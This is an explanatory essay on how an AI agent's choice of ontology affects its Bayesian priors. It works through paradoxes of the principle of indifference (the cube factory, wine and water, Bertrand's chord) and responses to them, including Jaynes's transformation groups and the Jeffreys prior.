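# Whether an AI agent's priors can be made independent of its choice of ontology

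## What are a prior and an ontology, and how does one affect the other?

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account. An ontology is the set of possibilities, variables and concepts the agent uses to describe the world. An agent cannot assign a probability to a possibility that its ontology leaves out. The ontology can also affect the probabilities of the possibilities it includes, because many rules for choosing a prior give different results depending on how the agent divides the same situation into cases, even when the evidence is the same. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about this problem for more than a century, and it is relevant to artificial agents that develop their own concepts as they learn.

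### Degrees of belief and the principle of indifference

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence, or subjective probability, of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* begins with a partition, which divides all possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is true. Credences in the cells must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the credence in any broader proposition is the sum of the credences in the cells where it holds. When evidence arrives, the agent conditions on it by setting its credence in every cell incompatible with the evidence to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. A person who gives each face of a die 1/6, and then learns that the die landed on an even number, ends with 1/3 on each of 2, 4 and 6.

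Conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the surviving cells, so the prior matters. Suppose a field researcher has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. The rules above do not settle whether she should become more confident that the next one will be black. Under some priors her confidence rises, and under others it stays the same or even falls. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule to keep bias out of the prior. The best-known candidate is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish between.

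Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921, but Laplace had already relied on the idea when he defined probability as the ratio of favourable cases to all "equally possible" ones. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in deriving the principle for finite partitions from a symmetry. If an agent is truly ignorant about which of n cells is true, swapping the labels on any two cells should not change its beliefs. Any two cells therefore have the same probability, and since the total is 1, each has probability 1/n.

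That derivation is hard to fault as it stands, but Eva notes in *Principles of Indifference* that philosophers widely reject the principle, despite its apparent plausibility, because it leads to paradox. The weakness is that the derivation assumes a set of n cells without justifying the choice of cells. *Typical Worlds* (2019) states that the content of the principle always depends on a choice of partition, and that the partition people find natural often just reflects their interests.

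### The colourful object

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* illustrates the difficulty using the example of an agent that knows nothing about an object and wants to assign a probability to the object being colourful.

If the agent's language contains only the proposition "colourful", there are two possible states, and indifference gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has separate propositions for red, blue and green, and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8. If the agent instead uses four mutually exclusive states (red, blue, green and colourless), each gets 1/4, and the probability of "colourful" is 3/4.

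| Description | States | Probability of "colourful" | After learning "not red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposition | 2 | 1/2 | The agent cannot express this evidence |
| Three separate propositions | 8 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| Four exclusive states | 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 |

The last column shows the result of conditioning on "not red". In the eight-state description, this leaves four states, three of them colourful. In the four-state description, it leaves three states, two of them colourful. The disagreement therefore persists after the evidence, at least for a while, and an agent with the coarsest language cannot represent the evidence at all.

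The gap between 7/8 and 3/4 arises because separate propositions allow an object to be red and blue at once, as a striped flag is, while the exclusive states do not. Overlooking this difference leads to a common mistake, which *The Principles of Probability* (2025) illustrates with a book of unknown colour. The mistaken argument is that the book is either red or not red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so three mutually exclusive colours have a total probability of 3/2. If the colours can overlap, probabilities of 1/2 are consistent, and red, blue and green each have that probability in the eight-state description.

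An agent's prior can still depend on its ontology when the agent has partial knowledge. Halpern and Koller suppose that an agent knows only that half of all birds fly, and otherwise spreads its probability as evenly as this allows (the rule of maximum entropy, which generalizes indifference). If its basic propositions are "bird" and "flies", there are four possible states, and the probability that a given thing is a bird is 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three states, because every flying bird is a bird. The thing is a bird in two of them, so the probability is 2/3.

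One could reply that the choice of language is itself a kind of information. A person who distinguishes three colours presumably has a reason to, and Halpern and Koller point out that machine learning researchers have long accepted that no system learns from evidence without some bias. But they also describe a case in which this reply looks weak. Suppose one agent has a temperature sensor and a motion sensor, another has a colour sensor and a distance sensor, and neither has observed anything yet. Both can talk about the distance to a tree. If vocabulary is allowed to shape belief, the two may have different beliefs about that distance, and they would have to swap those beliefs if they swapped sensors, even with no new observations.

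### How an ontology can change

The mildest change of ontology is a one-to-one redescription. In a finite partition, this only renames the cells, so four cells with probability 1/4 each still have 1/4 each. A one-to-one change in the quantity that describes the possibilities is called a reparametrization. If that quantity is continuous, a prior that is uniform over the old quantity may not be uniform over the new one.

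Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take an urn in which an unknown fraction θ of the balls is black. Indifference over θ means a uniform density between 0 and 1, so that every interval gets a probability equal to its length. But one could equally describe the urn by √θ, which also runs from 0 to 1 and carries exactly the same information. Consider the claim that at most a quarter of the balls are black. In terms of θ it covers the interval from 0 to 1/4 and gets probability 1/4. In terms of √θ it covers the interval from 0 to 1/2 and gets probability 1/2. The square root stretches some intervals more than others, and a uniform density cannot survive uneven stretching. It does survive a change of units, since going from feet to metres shrinks every interval by the same factor. (The geometric paradoxes of indifference exploit uneven stretching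 of this sort.)

Refinement splits existing possibilities into finer ones. Halpern and Koller's analysis implies that, for finite partitions, assigning equal probabilities to the new cells keeps the old cells equally probable if every old cell splits into the same number of new ones. For example, dividing both "colourful" and "colourless" objects into large and small ones produces four cells and leaves the probability of "colourful" at 1/2. Dividing only the colourful objects into red, blue and green also produces four cells, but raises that probability to 3/4.

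Uneven splitting can change probabilities enormously. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine drawing a ball from the urn 1,000 times and putting it back each time. Indifference over the number of black balls drawn gives each count from 0 to 1,000 a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Indifference over the ordered sequences of black and white gives exactly 500 black balls a probability of about 2.5%, because roughly 10³⁰⁰ sequences have that count. Only one sequence is all black, so 1,000 black balls gets a probability with some 300 zeros after the decimal point.

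Regrouping covers the wider class of changes in which old and new categories do not match one to one, because some are split, merged or both. Norton recounts an example of merging from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and indifference gives France a probability of 1/3. If the last two are merged into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. Regrouping can also change continuous priors. Suppose an agent that used to record ravens as black or non-black begins to record them as black, white or coloured, and is indifferent over all the ways the raven population could divide among the three categories. The smaller the proportion θ of black ravens, the more ways there are to divide the rest between white and coloured, so the implied density of θ is 2(1 − θ). Direct indifference over θ would have given a constant density of 1. The probability that most ravens are black therefore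 falls from 1/2 to 1/4 because the agent now distinguishes white ravens from coloured ones.

Expansion adds a possibility outside all the old ones. An agent might think red, blue, green and colourless are the only possibilities, each with probability 1/4, and then think of yellow. The four old possibilities can stay equally probable, but they cannot each keep 1/4 if yellow is to get any probability. Under indifference, each drops to 1/5. Likewise, if the agent believed a quantity was between 0 and 1 and now believes it could be anything up to 2, the uniform density halves. If the range becomes the whole number line, indifference gives no prior, because a uniform density would have to be zero everywhere and would total zero instead of 1.

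Halpern and Koller's definition of a change of representation excludes expansion, the addition of new possibilities. They define an embedding, which maps every old event S to a new event f(S) and preserves "or" and "not". Since "S or not S" covers the whole old space, its image, "f(S) or not f(S)", covers the whole new space, and no possibility can lie outside it. Results about embeddings therefore apply to redescriptions of a fixed set of possibilities, and do not bear directly on an agent that discovers its set was too small.

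### Carrying a prior over and generating a new one

Some changes of ontology cause no problem, because a prior on a fine description fixes the probabilities on any coarser or equivalent one. Suppose the agent already has a prior of 0.5 for red, 0 for blue, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for colourless. If it now wants to distinguish only colourful things from colourless ones, it adds the probabilities of the three colours and gets 0.7 for colourful and 0.3 for colourless. The same holds for reparametrization. An agent with definite beliefs about an object's location can state them in Cartesian or polar coordinates. The two priors will look different but, as Halpern and Koller observe, they will agree about every region of space.

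A prior over coarse categories does not determine a prior over finer ones. If an agent assigns 0.7 to colourful and 0.3 to colourless, and then learns to tell red, blue and green apart, it knows only that the probabilities of those three colours must sum to 0.7. Red could have any value from 0 to 0.7. If the agent stops sorting objects by colour and sorts them by temperature, which cuts across the old categories, its prior over colours need not constrain the new probabilities at all.

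The paradoxical results above come from a different operation, in which a rule generates a prior from a description. Rathmanner and Hutter test such a rule by applying it to the old description, carrying the resulting prior over to the new description, and comparing it with the prior the rule generates directly from the new description. If the two priors agree, the rule is invariant under that change. For the urn, carrying the uniform prior over from θ to t = √θ gives the density 2t, whereas applying indifference directly to t gives the constant density 1, so indifference fails the test. A rule that passes for every equivalent description is representation independent, and an impossibility theorem limits what such a rule can achieve.

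If an agent's ontology already contained every distinction it would ever draw, the agent could choose one prior at the start and afterwards only add up the probabilities of cells. The way it described the world would then affect its probabilities only through that first choice.

### Agents whose concepts change

Systems that learn their own concepts do not start with such an ontology. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed three language models of about a billion parameters each through their initial training. They used sparse crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary of internal features for several saved stages of a model, to see which features appeared, persisted and vanished. In Pythia, early features tended to respond to particular word fragments such as "-ans", and later ones to whole classes such as plural nouns for people. In the multilingual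 model BLOOM, features that worked for a single language gave way to ones that covered several. New features kept appearing in Pythia even after its accuracy on grammar tests had levelled off. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports similar drift in a model that matches images with text. One feature initially responded to soccer players in general and later to Lionel Messi.

The analogy with partitions is loose. A feature inside a network is not yet a cell in a partition, neither study measured probabilities over features, and Bayazit and colleagues concede that labelling features involves some subjective judgement. Still, the two studies' results make it implausible that such a network fixes its vocabulary before learning any facts in it. Good predictions do not determine the vocabulary, since two models can make exactly the same predictions with radically different internal structures, as *Natural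 Latents* (2025) stresses.

When an agent that sets its priors by indifference learns finer distinctions, it must either let its priors depend on the order in which it acquired its concepts or change them without new evidence. Suppose two agents both distinguish red, blue, green and colourless, and neither has observed anything. The first had all four states from the beginning and gives red 1/4. The second began with "colourful" and "colourless" at 1/2 each, learned the three colours later, and divided the 1/2 for "colourful" equally among them, so it gives red 1/6. For a bet that pays $100 if the object is red, the first would pay up to $25 and the second up to about $16.67, only because they acquired their concepts in a different order. The second agent could instead discard its old prior and apply indifference to the four states. It would then agree with the first, but its probability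 that the object is colourful would have risen from 1/2 to 3/4 without any observation.

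## Why does treating possibilities as equally likely lead to contradictions?

An agent that uses the principle of indifference can contradict itself if it can describe one quantity in two ways, even without learning new concepts.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot. An agent that knows nothing else about the factory has to estimate the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 foot.

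Suppose an agent knows only that a cube's side is between 0 and 1 foot long, and must assign a probability to the side being at most 1/2 foot. If it spreads its probability evenly over side lengths, the answer is 1/2. But the side is at most 1/2 foot exactly when each face has an area of at most 1/4 of a square foot. Face areas also range from 0 to 1 square foot, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4, as Smithson notes in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*. The same cube has a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. The average side length also differs, at 6 inches under the first prior, 8 inches under the second and 9 inches under the third.

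The cause is the same uneven stretching as in the urn example. If x has density p(x), and y is a smooth one-to-one function of x, then y has density p(x) × |dx/dy|. A constant density stays constant only if y is a linear function of x, and squaring and cubing are not linear. In terms of the side s, a uniform density over area becomes 2s and a uniform density over volume becomes 3s², so both make large cubes more probable than small ones.

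### Wine and water

An older puzzle, from the mathematician Richard von Mises, is harder to answer by calling one quantity more basic than the others, as one might call the side of a cube more basic than its area or volume. A glass contains wine and water, and the agent knows only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. What is the probability that the ratio is at most 2?

The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3, an interval of length 8/3. The claim that this ratio is at most 2 is true on the part from 1/3 to 2, which has length 5/3, so a uniform density over the ratio of wine to water gives the claim a probability of 5/8. But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and the claim is true when that ratio is at least 1/2. The part from 1/2 to 3 has length 5/2, so a uniform density over the ratio of water to wine gives the same claim a probability of 15/16.

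Norton considers this the strongest form of the paradox, provided both ratios have the same range. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" then turns one description into the other, so any feature that might favour one ratio also belongs to the other. Yet a uniform density over the ratio of wine to water gives a probability of 3/4 that the glass holds more wine than water, while a uniform density over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/4. Norton concludes that the principle applies to neither ratio. The agent could instead use a quantity that is symmetric between the two liquids, such as the fraction of the mixture that is wine. A uniform density over that fraction gives 5/6 for the original question, but a uniform density over the logarithm of the ratio, which is also symmetric, gives about 0.82.

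### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous of these puzzles in the 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a chord at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, sets out three ways to apply indifference:

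- **By angle.** Fix one end of the chord. The angle between the chord and the tangent at that point can be anything from 0° to 180°, and the chord is longer than the side when the angle is between 60° and 120°. The probability is 1/3.
- **By distance.** Fix the chord's direction. Its midpoint then lies somewhere on the diameter perpendicular to it, and the chord is longer when the midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
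- **By midpoint.** Let the midpoint fall anywhere in the circle. The chord is longer when the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The chord problem has the same structure as the cube factory. Let d be the chord's distance from the centre of a circle of radius 1. The distance method assigns a uniform distribution to d, the midpoint method to d², and the angle method to an angle whose cosine is d.

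Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that the midpoint method is faulty because all diameters share one midpoint, the centre, so the method gives them zero probability. The same objection seems to apply to the other two methods, since a uniform density over distances gives zero probability to a distance of exactly zero, and the angle method gives zero probability to an angle of exactly 90°. Even if the objection succeeds against the midpoint method, the angle method's answer of 1/3 still conflicts with the distance method's 1/2.

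Shackel's more useful point is that when the possibilities form a continuum, an agent needs a measure of size before it can be indifferent. It cannot give each point an equal share and add the shares up, so it has to decide which sets of points are the same size and give those sets the same probability. Matching points one to one does not settle which sets are the same size, because the points of a one-inch line can be matched one to one with the points of a two-inch line. Shackel finds no natural measure on the set of chords.

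### What is different about finite cases

With finitely many possibilities, an agent can count them, and contradictions arise only from splitting some cells more than others, as with the colourful object. Eva shows the connection with a version of the cube factory in which sides can be up to 2 feet long. One partition has two cells, for sides of 0 to 1 foot and 1 to 2 feet. Another has four, for face areas of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square feet. The cell for short sides is the same as the cell for the smallest areas, but the partition by area splits the other cell into three. The probability of a short side therefore drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

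Using a finer grid does not remove the contradiction. If the agent divides the possible side lengths into 1,000 equal steps, 500 of them are at most 1 foot. If it divides the possible areas into 1,000 equal steps, only 250 of them correspond to sides of at most 1 foot. The two answers stay at 1/2 and 1/4 however small the steps become. A finite problem might have basic cases that cannot be split further, but every interval on a continuum can be split again.

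### Is the question incomplete?

Marinoff responds in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* by arguing that Bertrand posed the problem vaguely and that each clear version of it has a consistent answer. Drawing a chord through a random point on the circumference is a different procedure from drawing one through a random point inside the circle, so it is unsurprising that they give different probabilities. Marinoff distinguishes seven clear versions of the problem and allows that there may be infinitely many.

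This is plainly right about cases where the procedure is known. If the factory's machine has a dial for side length and someone spins the dial, the answer is 1/2. But van Fraassen objected that the principle was supposed to supply a probability when such information is missing. If someone has to tell the agent which quantity is uniform, the principle has no work left to do. (The physicist E. T. Jaynes took the opposite line and argued that the symmetries of the chord problem already determine its answer.)

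Being indifferent between the procedures does not resolve the contradiction, because the result depends on how the agent groups them. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36. But the agent could first divide the procedures into those that choose a midpoint from the whole circle and those that do not. If it gives each group 1/2, then divides the second group's half equally between angle and distance, the average is 1/3. Shackel makes the general objection that indifference between probability measures requires a measure on the set of those measures. There are again many to choose from, so the same paradox arises.

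An agent that does not know which concepts are right can apply Marinoff's response, since it only has to notice that the question has several readings. But it then learns that it needs more information, and it still has no prior.

### Is one partition the right one?

A more ambitious response holds that some ways of dividing the possibilities are better than others, and some do look clearly worse. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. But one could also divide the possibilities into a three, a four and something else, which gives "four" a probability of 1/3, and then divide fours into clubs and non-clubs, which gives the four of clubs 1/6. Hardly anyone finds this second division tempting, but it is difficult to find a rule that explains why.

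Keynes suggested that indifference should apply only to alternatives that do not split further. This rule favours dividing a deck into its 52 cards. In his example of a man of unknown nationality, who could be from France, Ireland or Great Britain, it also prevents Ireland and Great Britain from being merged, so France keeps its probability of 1/3. But Great Britain splits into England, Scotland and Wales, which lowers the probability of France to 1/5. In practice the agent has to use the finest partition it knows of, so its prior depends on how many distinctions it has learned.

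Indifference over the finest partition can also make learning impossible. Huemer describes a process that produces either A or B on each trial. The finest partition lists every possible sequence of results, so suppose the agent gives each sequence the same probability. After 98 As in a row, the next result can be A or B, and the two resulting sequences started with the same probability. The agent therefore still gives A a probability of 1/2 on the next trial, as it would after any other results. If it is instead indifferent over the possible proportions of As (with every order equally likely for a given proportion), its probability for another A rises to 99/100.

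Huemer himself proposes applying indifference at the level that explains the others. In this explanatory order, causes come before effects, earlier states before later ones, and parts before wholes. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green marbles, and switches a lamp on if and only if the marble is red. Indifference over "on" and "off" gives the lamp a 1/2 probability of being on, while indifference over the colours gives 1/3. The draw explains the lamp's state, so the proposal gives 1/3, which seems right. The proposal also allows learning from past results. If the process has a fixed objective chance of producing A, that chance explains the sequence of results, and indifference over its possible values gives 99/100 again.

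The proposal works less well when the agent does not know what explains what. Huemer discusses a 100-mile drive that took between one and two hours. Indifference over durations gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took at most an hour and a half, and indifference over average speeds gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3, because speed determines how long the trip takes. But a driver who has to arrive at noon adjusts the speed to fit the time. The cube factory raises the same problem. In a later popular essay, *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, Huemer argues that the number of molecules in a cube explains its size and is proportional to its volume, so the answer is 1/8. A reader replied that the manufacturer's intentions come even earlier in the explanation, and that anyone who wants to make cubes has to measure edges, which points to 1/2. Both explanations are plausible, and the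 agent does not know enough about the factory to choose between them.

Huemer accepts that agents often do not know the most basic level. He advises using the most basic level the agent is aware of. If the agent later discovers a deeper one, it should change its probabilities to what they would have been had it known about that level all along. This change is not conditioning on evidence. The prior therefore still depends on the agent's current concepts.

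When theories disagree about what explains what, Huemer recommends giving them equal probability. Smithson recounts Huemer's example of a correlation between emotions and political beliefs. The emotions might cause the beliefs, the beliefs might cause the emotions, or the correlation might be a coincidence, so each theory gets 1/3. But this list leaves out the possibility that something else causes both. An agent that thinks of this fourth theory gives each 1/4, so the list of theories is another partition that depends on what the agent has thought of.

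Smithson also attacks the argument about learning. Suppose that on one hypothesis the chance of A is fixed for all time, and on another it is fixed up to the present and zero from now on. Both fit the past equally well, so no past run of As can favour either. If these are the only two hypotheses and the agent gives them equal priors, after 98 As its probability for another A is just under 1/2. Explanatory priority does not count against the second hypothesis, contrived as it looks, because both hypotheses describe laws at the same level. To dismiss it, the agent needs a reason to prefer some concepts to others.

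Metaphysicians call a property natural if the things that share it really resemble one another, and many of them hold that "green" is more natural than an artificial predicate such as "green until today and blue afterwards". Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, proposes that agents give higher priors to more natural hypotheses. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, explains that Bradley's method depends on how simply one can describe a possible world in a language whose predicates stand for natural properties, and objects that there is no agreed way to measure that simplicity. An agent that starts from ignorance would also need the right language before it began. Naturalness doesn't help with the wine and water problem either, because the ratio of wine to water is exactly as natural as the ratio of water to wine.

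If some feature does privilege one description, Norton asks, do the paradoxes not return for an agent that doesn't know about that feature? None of these proposals resolves this problem well. Using the finest available partition is the only one an agent can apply without knowing which concepts are right, but its results change whenever the agent learns a new distinction.

### Wilcox's defence

In *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference and Against the Wide Interval View*, Wilcox (2019) defends the principle only where there are finitely many outcomes and exactly one correct way to partition them, which excludes most of these cases.

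Wilcox's argument uses two urns. Every ball in the first is black or white, and every ball in the second is one of ten colours, including black. You know nothing about the proportions in either urn or how they were filled. You draw one ball from an urn of your choice and win a million dollars if it is black. Most people would presumably choose the first urn. Wilcox takes this to show that adding possible outcomes should lower one's confidence in each of them. He argues that the principle of indifference explains why, since it gives black a probability of 1/2 in the first urn and 1/10 in the second.

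The intuition is strong, but it supports only part of the principle. Someone who gave black 0.4 and white 0.6 in the first urn, and no colour more than 0.3 in the second, would also choose the first urn. Wilcox also needs the premise that equal evidence calls for equal confidence to conclude that the colours within each urn are equally likely.

The most serious objection concerns the number of outcomes. If every ball in a third urn is black, red or blue, indifference gives black a probability of 1/3 there and 1/2 in the first urn, so the first urn is the better bet. If you then take a job in a paint shop and learn to distinguish ten shades of white, the first urn has eleven possible colours instead of two. Its probability of black falls to 1/11, and by the same reasoning the third urn becomes the better bet, although neither urn has changed. Wilcox knows that the argument needs a correct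 partition but doesn't analyse what makes one correct. He says people can recognize correct partitions without a definition, much as they recognize chairs. He also argues that even if rival partitions always exist, an agent may apply the principle as long as it is unaware of them. He compares this to someone who knows that 99% of a population has brown eyes and may reasonably be 99% confident that a particular member does, even if that member in fact belongs to a blue-eyed family.

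The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fact about the blue-eyed family is relevant to the answer, while learning to tell ivory from cream gives you no information about how many balls in the urn are black. An agent with human intuitions about colour may well choose the same partition as most people, but Wilcox's defence provides no method for an agent that has different concepts or has not settled on any.

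### Giving up the principle

Bertrand concluded that the principle of indifference does not apply when there are infinitely many possibilities. In a 2007 paper, Shackel goes further, arguing that the chord paradox refutes the general principle, at least on the standard theory of probability. He is more ambivalent in his later work. In the paper on Brentano, he calls the principle a necessary truth, because it makes no sense for events to differ in probability when the agent has no reason to distinguish them. His 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, which has the same title as the 2007 paper, proposes a more general principle that limits where indifference applies. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom find that replacing indifference with maximum entropy also fails to resolve the chord paradox and creates a new one.

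*Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (2025) casts doubt on related principles by considering regions on the surface of a sphere, including some so irregular that they have no area. It argues that one symmetry principle is inconsistent and should be rejected. It also finds that even the weaker principle that rotating the sphere should not change which of two regions is more probable conflicts with ordinary judgements about probability. Norton and Eva respond to the paradoxes by keeping the idea of equal treatment and giving up precise numerical probabilities.

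An agent that drops the principle of indifference but keeps precise probabilities still needs a prior. Huemer points out that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence depends on the agent's probabilities before the evidence, so an agent with no priors cannot draw conclusions from any amount of data. Subjective Bayesians allow the agent to simply pick a prior. This removes the contradiction, because the agent can convert a single prior over the cube's side into probabilities for its area and volume without applying indifference again. But every continuous prior over the side is uniform over some function of the side, just as the density 3s² is uniform over volume. Picking a prior therefore in effect means picking a quantity to be indifferent about, and the agent has no rule for choosing that quantity.

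## Can symmetry single out the right prior?

Jaynes thought that an agent could find the right quantity to be indifferent about by examining its own ignorance. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, starts from a requirement that is hard to dispute: if an agent has the same prior information in two problems, it should assign the same prior in both. Now suppose the agent alters a problem, for example by changing the unit of measurement, and knows exactly as much about the altered problem as it did about the original. Its prior must then have the same form in both, which rules out most priors. Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups. (Mathematicians call a collection of changes a group if carrying out two of them in a row, or undoing one, always gives another change in the collection.)

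### Location and scale

Suppose measurements scatter around an unknown true value μ, and the number σ describes how widely. Statisticians call μ a location parameter because adding 5 to every measurement adds 5 to μ. They call σ a scale parameter because doubling every measurement doubles σ.

Let f be an agent's density for μ. A second agent puts the zero point of its ruler somewhere else, so it writes the same true value as μ + b. If the two agents have the same beliefs about the world, the second agent's density g must satisfy g(μ + b) = f(μ), which only converts one description into the other. But if both agents are completely ignorant of the location, they are in the same state of knowledge, so f and g must be the same function. Then f(μ + b) = f(μ) for every b, so f must be constant.

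The argument for σ is similar. If the second agent uses different units, it writes σ as aσ. Every interval becomes a times as long, so the density is divided by a, and g(aσ) = f(σ)/a. The agents are equally ignorant, so f and g are again the same function, and f(aσ) = f(σ)/a. Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/σ. This prior gives the range from 1 to 10 the same probability as the range from 10 to 100. Jaynes derives the same form for the rate of a random process, using two observers whose watches run at different speeds.

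The 1/σ prior partly solves the cube factory problem. A density proportional to 1/s over the side s converts into densities proportional to 1/area and 1/volume, so all three quantities get a prior of the same form. If the sides ranged from 1/8 foot to 1 foot, the probability of a side of at most 1/2 foot would be 2/3 whichever quantity the agent used, because two of the three doublings between 1/8 and 1 lie below 1/2. But van Fraassen's cubes can be arbitrarily small. The prior gives equal probability to each halving of the side, and there are infinitely many halvings between 1/2 and 0, so the probabilities cannot add up to 1. The agent has to choose a minimum side, and the answer depends on its choice, rising from 2/3 with a minimum of 1/8 foot to 5/6 with a minimum of 1/64 foot.

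A prior is improper if its total probability is infinite, as it is for a constant density over the whole number line. Improper priors often lead to ordinary probabilities once data arrive. Jaynes treats them as idealizations, since moving a problem from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, or from the size of an atom to that of the galaxy, would always change what an agent knows. He argues that the prior should still have the same form within the range where the agent is ignorant.

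To use the 1/σ prior, the agent must also know that σ is a scale parameter, and that knowledge comes from a model of how the measurements arise. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, had suggested the 1/σ form for any quantity known to be positive, but Jaynes shows that positivity is not enough. One can write a location parameter μ as λ − 1/λ, where λ is always positive, and a flat density over μ then becomes a density over λ proportional to 1 + 1/λ².

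### Jaynes's answer to Bertrand

Jaynes (1973) applies the method to Bertrand's chord problem in *The Well-Posed Problem*. He imagines tossing a long straw onto a circle on the floor and asks how often the resulting chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. He argues that the answer cannot depend on the circle's size or position, since the problem does not specify either.

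The first symmetry to consider is size. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle around the same centre. If the distribution of chords must look the same in both circles, the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius from the centre must be x^q for some constant q. This rules out the angle method, which does not have this form. A chord is long when its midpoint is less than half the radius from the centre, so the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. The distance method has q = 1 and gives 1/2, while the midpoint method has q = 2 and gives 1/4.

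Requiring the distribution to be the same wherever the circle sits rules out one of the remaining two. If the circle moves slightly, the same straws form different chords, with different midpoints. Jaynes shows that the distribution stays the same only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a circle 5 inches across, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution. Jaynes explains that any other pattern of straws would produce different distributions on slightly displaced circles. Someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such a pattern consistently.

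This is a real prediction from very little information, and it answers those who thought that only frequency data could settle such a question. But the information includes how the straws fall. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the result depended on the choice of straws, because that choice determined which equation expressed the requirement that moving the circle makes no difference. With other procedures, the same symmetries lead to Bertrand's other answers.

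For example, one could throw a dart and let the point it hits be the midpoint of the chord. When the circle moves, that point stays where it was and becomes the midpoint of a different chord. The density must then be the same at every point of the floor, so q = 2 and the probability of a long chord is 1/4. Or one could stand at the centre, spin a needle to choose a point on the circumference, and spin it again at that point to choose the chord's direction. The problem doesn't specify which way the person faces for either spin, so both angles have constant densities and the probability is 1/3.

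Drory also tried a procedure that picks chords directly, as a straw does, because one might object that the dart and the needle pick points and angles instead. The procedure was to balance a pointed stick on the circumference and let it fall. Of 700 attempts, 363 fell across the circle, and 123 of those (34%) gave a long chord. The symmetries predict 1/3 for this procedure, so Jaynes's method passes this test as well, with a different answer.

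Drory seems right to conclude that transformation groups are useful for calculating a distribution once someone has specified the procedure, but cannot be used to choose the procedure. An agent that uses them is therefore about where Marinoff left it, with several clear questions and no way to tell which one it faces.

### Which symmetries count?

Jaynes says that every circumstance left out of a problem defines a symmetry that the solution must have. Many of these symmetries are useless. For example, Bertrand did not mention the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, but an agent learns nothing from knowing that the answer cannot depend on it. Jaynes also admits that he does not know how to apply the method unambiguously to von Mises's wine-and-water problem. He suggests that it leaves so much unspecified that no prior could respect all the symmetries.

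Someone therefore has to choose which symmetries to impose, and reasonable choices can conflict even in the basic problem of estimating a location μ and a scale σ together. Jaynes shifts μ by any amount and separately stretches σ by a factor a, which gives a joint density proportional to 1/σ. But changing from inches to centimetres stretches both μ and σ by the same factor. The area of each small region of pairs (μ, σ) then grows by a factor of a² instead of a, and the same reasoning gives a density proportional to 1/σ².

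The difference matters when data are scarce. If an agent takes two measurements with normally distributed errors, the 1/σ prior always gives a probability of 1/2 that the true value lies between them, and the 1/σ² prior gives about 0.71. Two such measurements fall on opposite sides of the true value half the time. This is a good reason to prefer 1/σ, but it is based on long-run performance, whereas ignorance of the units alone led to 1/σ².

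### The Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys published a more general rule in 1946, which takes the prior from the experiment that the agent is going to perform. It relies on Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the data are to the unknown parameter. If p(x|θ) is the probability of data x when the parameter is θ, the Fisher information is

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²],

where E stands for the average over the data that θ would produce. The information is high where a small change in θ makes a large difference to the probabilities of the data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ).

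The chain rule makes the prior invariant under reparametrization. If ψ is a smooth one-to-one function of θ, then the derivative of log p with respect to θ equals its derivative with respect to ψ, multiplied by dψ/dθ. Squaring and averaging gives I(θ) = I(ψ)(dψ/dθ)², so √I(θ) = √I(ψ) × |dψ/dθ|, which is how any density converts from ψ to θ. An agent that applies the rule to θ therefore gets the same prior as one that applies the rule to ψ and converts the result.

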